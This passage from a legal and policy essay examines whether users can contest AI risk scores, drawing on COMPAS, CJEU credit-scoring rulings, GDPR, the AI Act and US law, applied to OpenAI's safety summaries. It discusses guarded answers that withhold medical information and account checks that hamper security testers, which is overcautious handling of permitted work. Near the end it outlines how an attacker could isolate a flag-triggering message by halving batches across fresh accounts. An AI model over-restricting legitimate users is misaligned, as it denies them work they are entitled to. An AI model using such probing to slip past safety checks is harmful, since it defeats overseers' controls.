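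Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the scores because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he had seen the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including a count of 12 earlier arrests, so he could point out factual mistakes or argue that other evidence contradicted the scores. The sentencing judge also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

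However, the court limited how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the formula is secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often;
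- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

These warnings advise caution but don't specify how much a judge should discount a score. Loomis could check his number of recorded arrests, but not whether COMPAS gave them too much weight. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. Such a person could confirm that every answer behind the score was correct and still have a misleading score.

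Loomis, like the couple in the Humphries case, relied on the constitutional right to a fair procedure. That right restrains governments, so it does not bind OpenAI. Loomis also had more information for contesting his score than a ChatGPT user has, because OpenAI has published no way for users to read their safety summaries.

The court's requirement of independent reasons would also be hard to apply to these summaries, because the summaries have the most effect when the new message looks harmless by itself. Account-level checks fit the requirement better because the system still judges each answer on its content.

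### When producing a score is a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers private companies as well as governments. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal effects on a person or affect that person "similarly significantly".

A German woman tested this rule after a lender refused her a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what it held about her and asked it to delete data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

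The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor SCHUFA score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The CJEU wanted to close the gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

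Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

Microsoft's abuse score for app users is closer to SCHUFA's score than anything OpenAI has described is, because Microsoft calculates the score and another company, the app's developer, decides what to do with it. If developers suspended nearly everyone with a high score, Microsoft could be making automated decisions under this ruling. Microsoft advises developers to check other evidence first, but this would help its defence only if they followed the advice.

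### The explanation a company owes

An Austrian case settled what a company must explain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested her credit was good.

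In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a company that had scored a woman must explain in plain language which of her data it used and how it actually used them. The company could, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An expert appointed by a Vienna court had thought she needed the mathematical formula, the value it gave each fact about her, and a list of scores from the year around her own. The CJEU held that a formula alone is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

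The company also cannot refuse access just by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled against an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

Under this ruling, an explanation of a guarded answer might read: "ChatGPT left out the dose because a note from an earlier chat mentioned suicide. It would have included the dose without that note." For an account-level check, OpenAI might have to explain that recent cybersecurity requests caused the extra screening, and that the screening would stop after a period without such requests. Either explanation would let an innocent user respond, and neither would require OpenAI to publish its code.

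Enforcing this right has been slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had not explained itself adequately, and more than five years later the woman was still trying to enforce that decision.

### Is a guarded answer significant?

The duty to give this kind of explanation depends on whether Article 22 covers the decision. The same company writes and uses a safety summary, so the question of whether an outsider draws strongly on it does not arise. The guarded answer can itself be the decision. It is harder to determine whether that answer affects the user significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The GDPR's examples of significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

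The table gives a tentative assessment of measures that OpenAI has described.

| Measure | Does software decide alone? | Is the effect significant? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT adds a crisis line because of a safety summary | Apparently | Probably not |
| ChatGPT withholds medical information because of a safety summary | Apparently | Possibly, if the user needs it and has no other good source |
| An account-level check slows answers for a week | Apparently | Probably not |
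| Account-level checks disrupt a security tester's work for months | Apparently | More likely, especially if the tester loses income |
| OpenAI bans an account after human review | No, if the reviewer makes a real judgement | Probably, for someone who depends on the account |

The Austrian case concerned the refusal of a phone contract costing 10 euros a month, which suggests that the threshold may not be very high. But the CJEU did not rule on whether that refusal was significant. The refusal also left the customer with no contract at all, while a guarded answer may still contain most of what the user wanted.

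A decision reviewed by a human falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the reviewer has real influence on the result. If OpenAI's reviewers banned almost everyone the software flagged, a user could argue that the flag was the real decision, as the credit score was in the SCHUFA case. This argument is uncertain because the CJEU was concerned about a gap in legal protection when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it, whereas OpenAI could explain both the flag and the ban.

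OpenAI would face a serious legal problem if safety summaries were found to have a significant effect. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) justifies using data to prevent harm on the basis of legal obligations, OpenAI's or others' legitimate interests and, in some cases, someone's vital interests. Article 22 makes no exception for either kind of interest. OpenAI could argue that the summaries are necessary for its contract with the user, but automated decisions that use health data need either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, and a note about suicidal thoughts would almost certainly count as health data. OpenAI therefore has a strong legal reason, as well as a practical one, to keep the effects of an unchecked note small.

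### Can a user correct an inference?

Users in Europe can ask to see and correct their data even if it doesn't significantly affect them, so these rights may be more useful than Article 22 to someone with a mistaken safety summary. In the Austrian case, the CJEU confirmed that people can also ask for profiles a company has generated about them. In principle, this should include a safety summary, although OpenAI could argue that releasing some details would endanger other people.

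Some claims in the summary are easier to get corrected than others. "The user threatened a neighbour" is wrong if the words belonged to a character in a novel, and OpenAI can check this against the original chat. "The user may be suicidal" is harder to disprove, because a person in danger might also deny it. A fairer correction would replace the judgement with what the user wrote and when.

A numerical risk score is even harder to contest. Suppose a company gives each of 100 people a 30 percent risk of violence, and 30 of them later commit it. The score was accurate for the group, so the other 70 cannot prove it wrong by showing that they did not become violent. They could challenge the facts behind it, such as a message someone else sent from their account. If only 5 of the 100 became violent, the scoring method would be wrong, but no single user has the data to discover this, so a regulator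 would have to examine the whole system.

The right to object may work better for predictions. When a company relies on its legitimate interests to use someone's data, that person can object based on their particular situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. A nurse could object by explaining why they will keep asking about overdoses, without having to prove that a forecast is false.

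The rights OpenAI lists for its European users include seeing, correcting and deleting their personal data and objecting to how the company uses it, but not contesting an automated decision. OpenAI may keep some data longer after a user asks for its deletion, for example when it has banned the user's account.

People who use OpenAI's models through another company's app face a further obstacle, because the policy does not cover content that OpenAI processes for business customers. A user blocked through a safety identifier would normally have to ask the app's developer for an explanation, but the developer may know only that OpenAI returned an error. The CJEU tried to close a similar gap in the SCHUFA case.

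### The AI Act's bans

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of social scoring and certain predictions of crime. Both bans are narrower than their names suggest, so they may not cover a record of dangerous users.

The ban on social scoring applies to systems that evaluate people over a period of time using their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It covers private companies, but only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

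Using a safety summary of one conversation to adjust related answers for a month would probably be lawful under this test. A company that sold its users' risk scores to landlords would be much more likely to break the law, because it would be using private chats to decide who gets a home. Permanently restricting a user because of one joke could be disproportionate even if the score never left the company. OpenAI's account-level checks are harder to classify. Delaying an answer about a recipe because of the user's earlier security work uses data from one activity in another, but the delay is minor and a court might regard both activities as parts of the same service.

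The ban on crime prediction covers assessments of whether someone will commit an offence that are based solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. A trained reviewer who reads a user's description of a plan to attack a named person is relying on more than a profile. A system that searched years of chats and predicted violence from a user's loneliness, age and taste in films would be much closer to what the law forbids.

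The Act also requires some organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk AI system to help make decisions about them, and gives those people a right to an explanation in some cases. These duties apply to listed uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, but ordinary conversation with an assistant is not listed.

### Changes to EU law in 2025 and 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the final approval in June. The amendments include a new timetable for high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert notes that the agreement set fixed dates for the duty to inform people about such systems. The amendments do not appear to have weakened either ban on scoring people.

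The future of Article 22 is less settled. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate package of changes to data law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Liberties, another campaign group, warned that it would make it harder for people to access their data, which they usually need to do before they can correct a mistake.

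Member states resisted some of this. A draft of their compromise dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The negotiating position they agreed on October 21, 2026 keeps the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) criticizes the position as protecting trade secrets while weakening data protection. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

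### The United States

American law gives people strong rights over some scores and almost none over others. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them so. The person can get a copy of the report and dispute any errors, which the agency that compiled the report must investigate, usually within 30 days.

The Act generally does not cover a company's records of its own dealings with a customer, so it probably does not cover OpenAI's use of its own notes inside ChatGPT. If an AI company sold risk reports about its users to employers or insurers, the Act could apply, which would give users much stronger rights over the same information.

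California goes further than federal law. Residents can ask many businesses to disclose and correct personal information, including inferences that form a profile. From January 2027, businesses that use automated systems in place of human judgement for certain important decisions must also give people notice, an explanation and, with exceptions, a chance to opt out. These include decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and health care. An assistant that screens job applicants could come under these rules, but one that gives a cautious answer about painkillers probably does not, because answering a question is not the same as providing or denying health care.

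### Laws that require chatbots to detect danger

By contrast, nearly a dozen US states have passed laws that require operators of "companion chatbots" to detect signs of suicide or self-harm and refer users to help, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. State attorneys general usually enforce these laws, but people can also sue in several states, including California and Washington.

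Some of the laws require "evidence-based methods" of detection. The analysis found no method that is accurate, widely validated and usable on a large scale outside strictly clinical settings. Researchers have tried analysing people's language and sending them short surveys throughout the day, but both approaches depend on what people choose to report. Experts also do not agree on which signs best predict suicide.

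Language models can recognise explicit statements but are inconsistent with vaguer ones. In one test, a user had been wondering about death without thinking about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. More sensitive detection might have caught this case, but it might also flag philosophy students and people grieving for a parent.

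Most of these laws also require operators to report how many users they referred for help. The totals don't show how many people the system missed or how many referrals were unnecessary, so if a company's referrals double, it may be finding more people in danger or misreading more harmless messages.

Hanson also describes a conflict with privacy law. Oregon's law extends detection to a user's intent to harm themselves, which a chatbot may have to infer from indirect signs. Washington and Connecticut treat inferences about a person's mental health as protected health data and restrict their use. A company operating in several states could have to make an inference under one state's law that another state's law discourages.

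The analysis argues that effective detection requires companies to keep sensitive data, but this is true only for danger that becomes clear over several conversations. An assistant can recognise an explicit statement of suicidal intent and offer a crisis line in the same chat without storing a note about it. Lawmakers could require that immediate help and separately limit what a company may remember. Without such limits, companies have an incentive to store too much, because failing to detect a suicide risk could lead to a lawsuit, while a needlessly cautious answer probably won't.

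### Should the details of a flag stay secret?

Companies have a good reason to hide some details of their safety systems. If OpenAI announced that 20 suspicious requests in a week triggered an account-level check, an attacker could stop at 19. Northpointe had a weaker reason to keep its COMPAS formula secret, because defendants cannot erase past arrests to lower their scores. Hiding the formula mainly protected the company's product.

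A company can keep its rules secret and still show users the facts it holds about them. Users already know what they wrote, so learning which message was flagged tells them little about the threshold. But if OpenAI told a user that it had flagged a particular message as a cyberattack, the user could explain that the target was their own website.

Telling users which message triggered a flag would help attackers a little, but attackers may be able to find the message anyway. Suppose one of 40 messages triggers a visible warning. An attacker could send half of them from a new account, see whether the warning appears, and keep halving the group that contains the trigger, finding it in at most six tests. An honest user with one account cannot safely do this, because each test might count as another violation. For visible flags, secrecy may therefore hurt honest users more than determined attackers.

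The method works less well when several messages together cause the flag, or when the system gives no clear sign that it has flagged anyone. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for safety summaries about violence than for account warnings. It is weak when the company has a fact wrong, because the company can correct a false record of a threat without revealing how the system detects real threats.

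OpenAI already tells users more about its harsher measures than about its additional checks. Its help page on account warnings, suspensions and closures says that the notices include reasons, and it explains how to appeal. For the additional checks, OpenAI used to tell users that their conversations had "multiple flags" for possible cybersecurity risk, so they at least knew that their earlier activity was part of the problem. The newer message mentions only the current request.

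The Austrian ruling suggests a way to handle details that should stay secret. OpenAI could show the user the disputed message and the claim OpenAI made about them, but give the threshold only to a regulator or court. The user could then correct the facts, and the regulator or court could check whether the threshold was reasonable. But a safety summary might expire long before a court reached a decision, so most users would need a faster review than the courts can provide.
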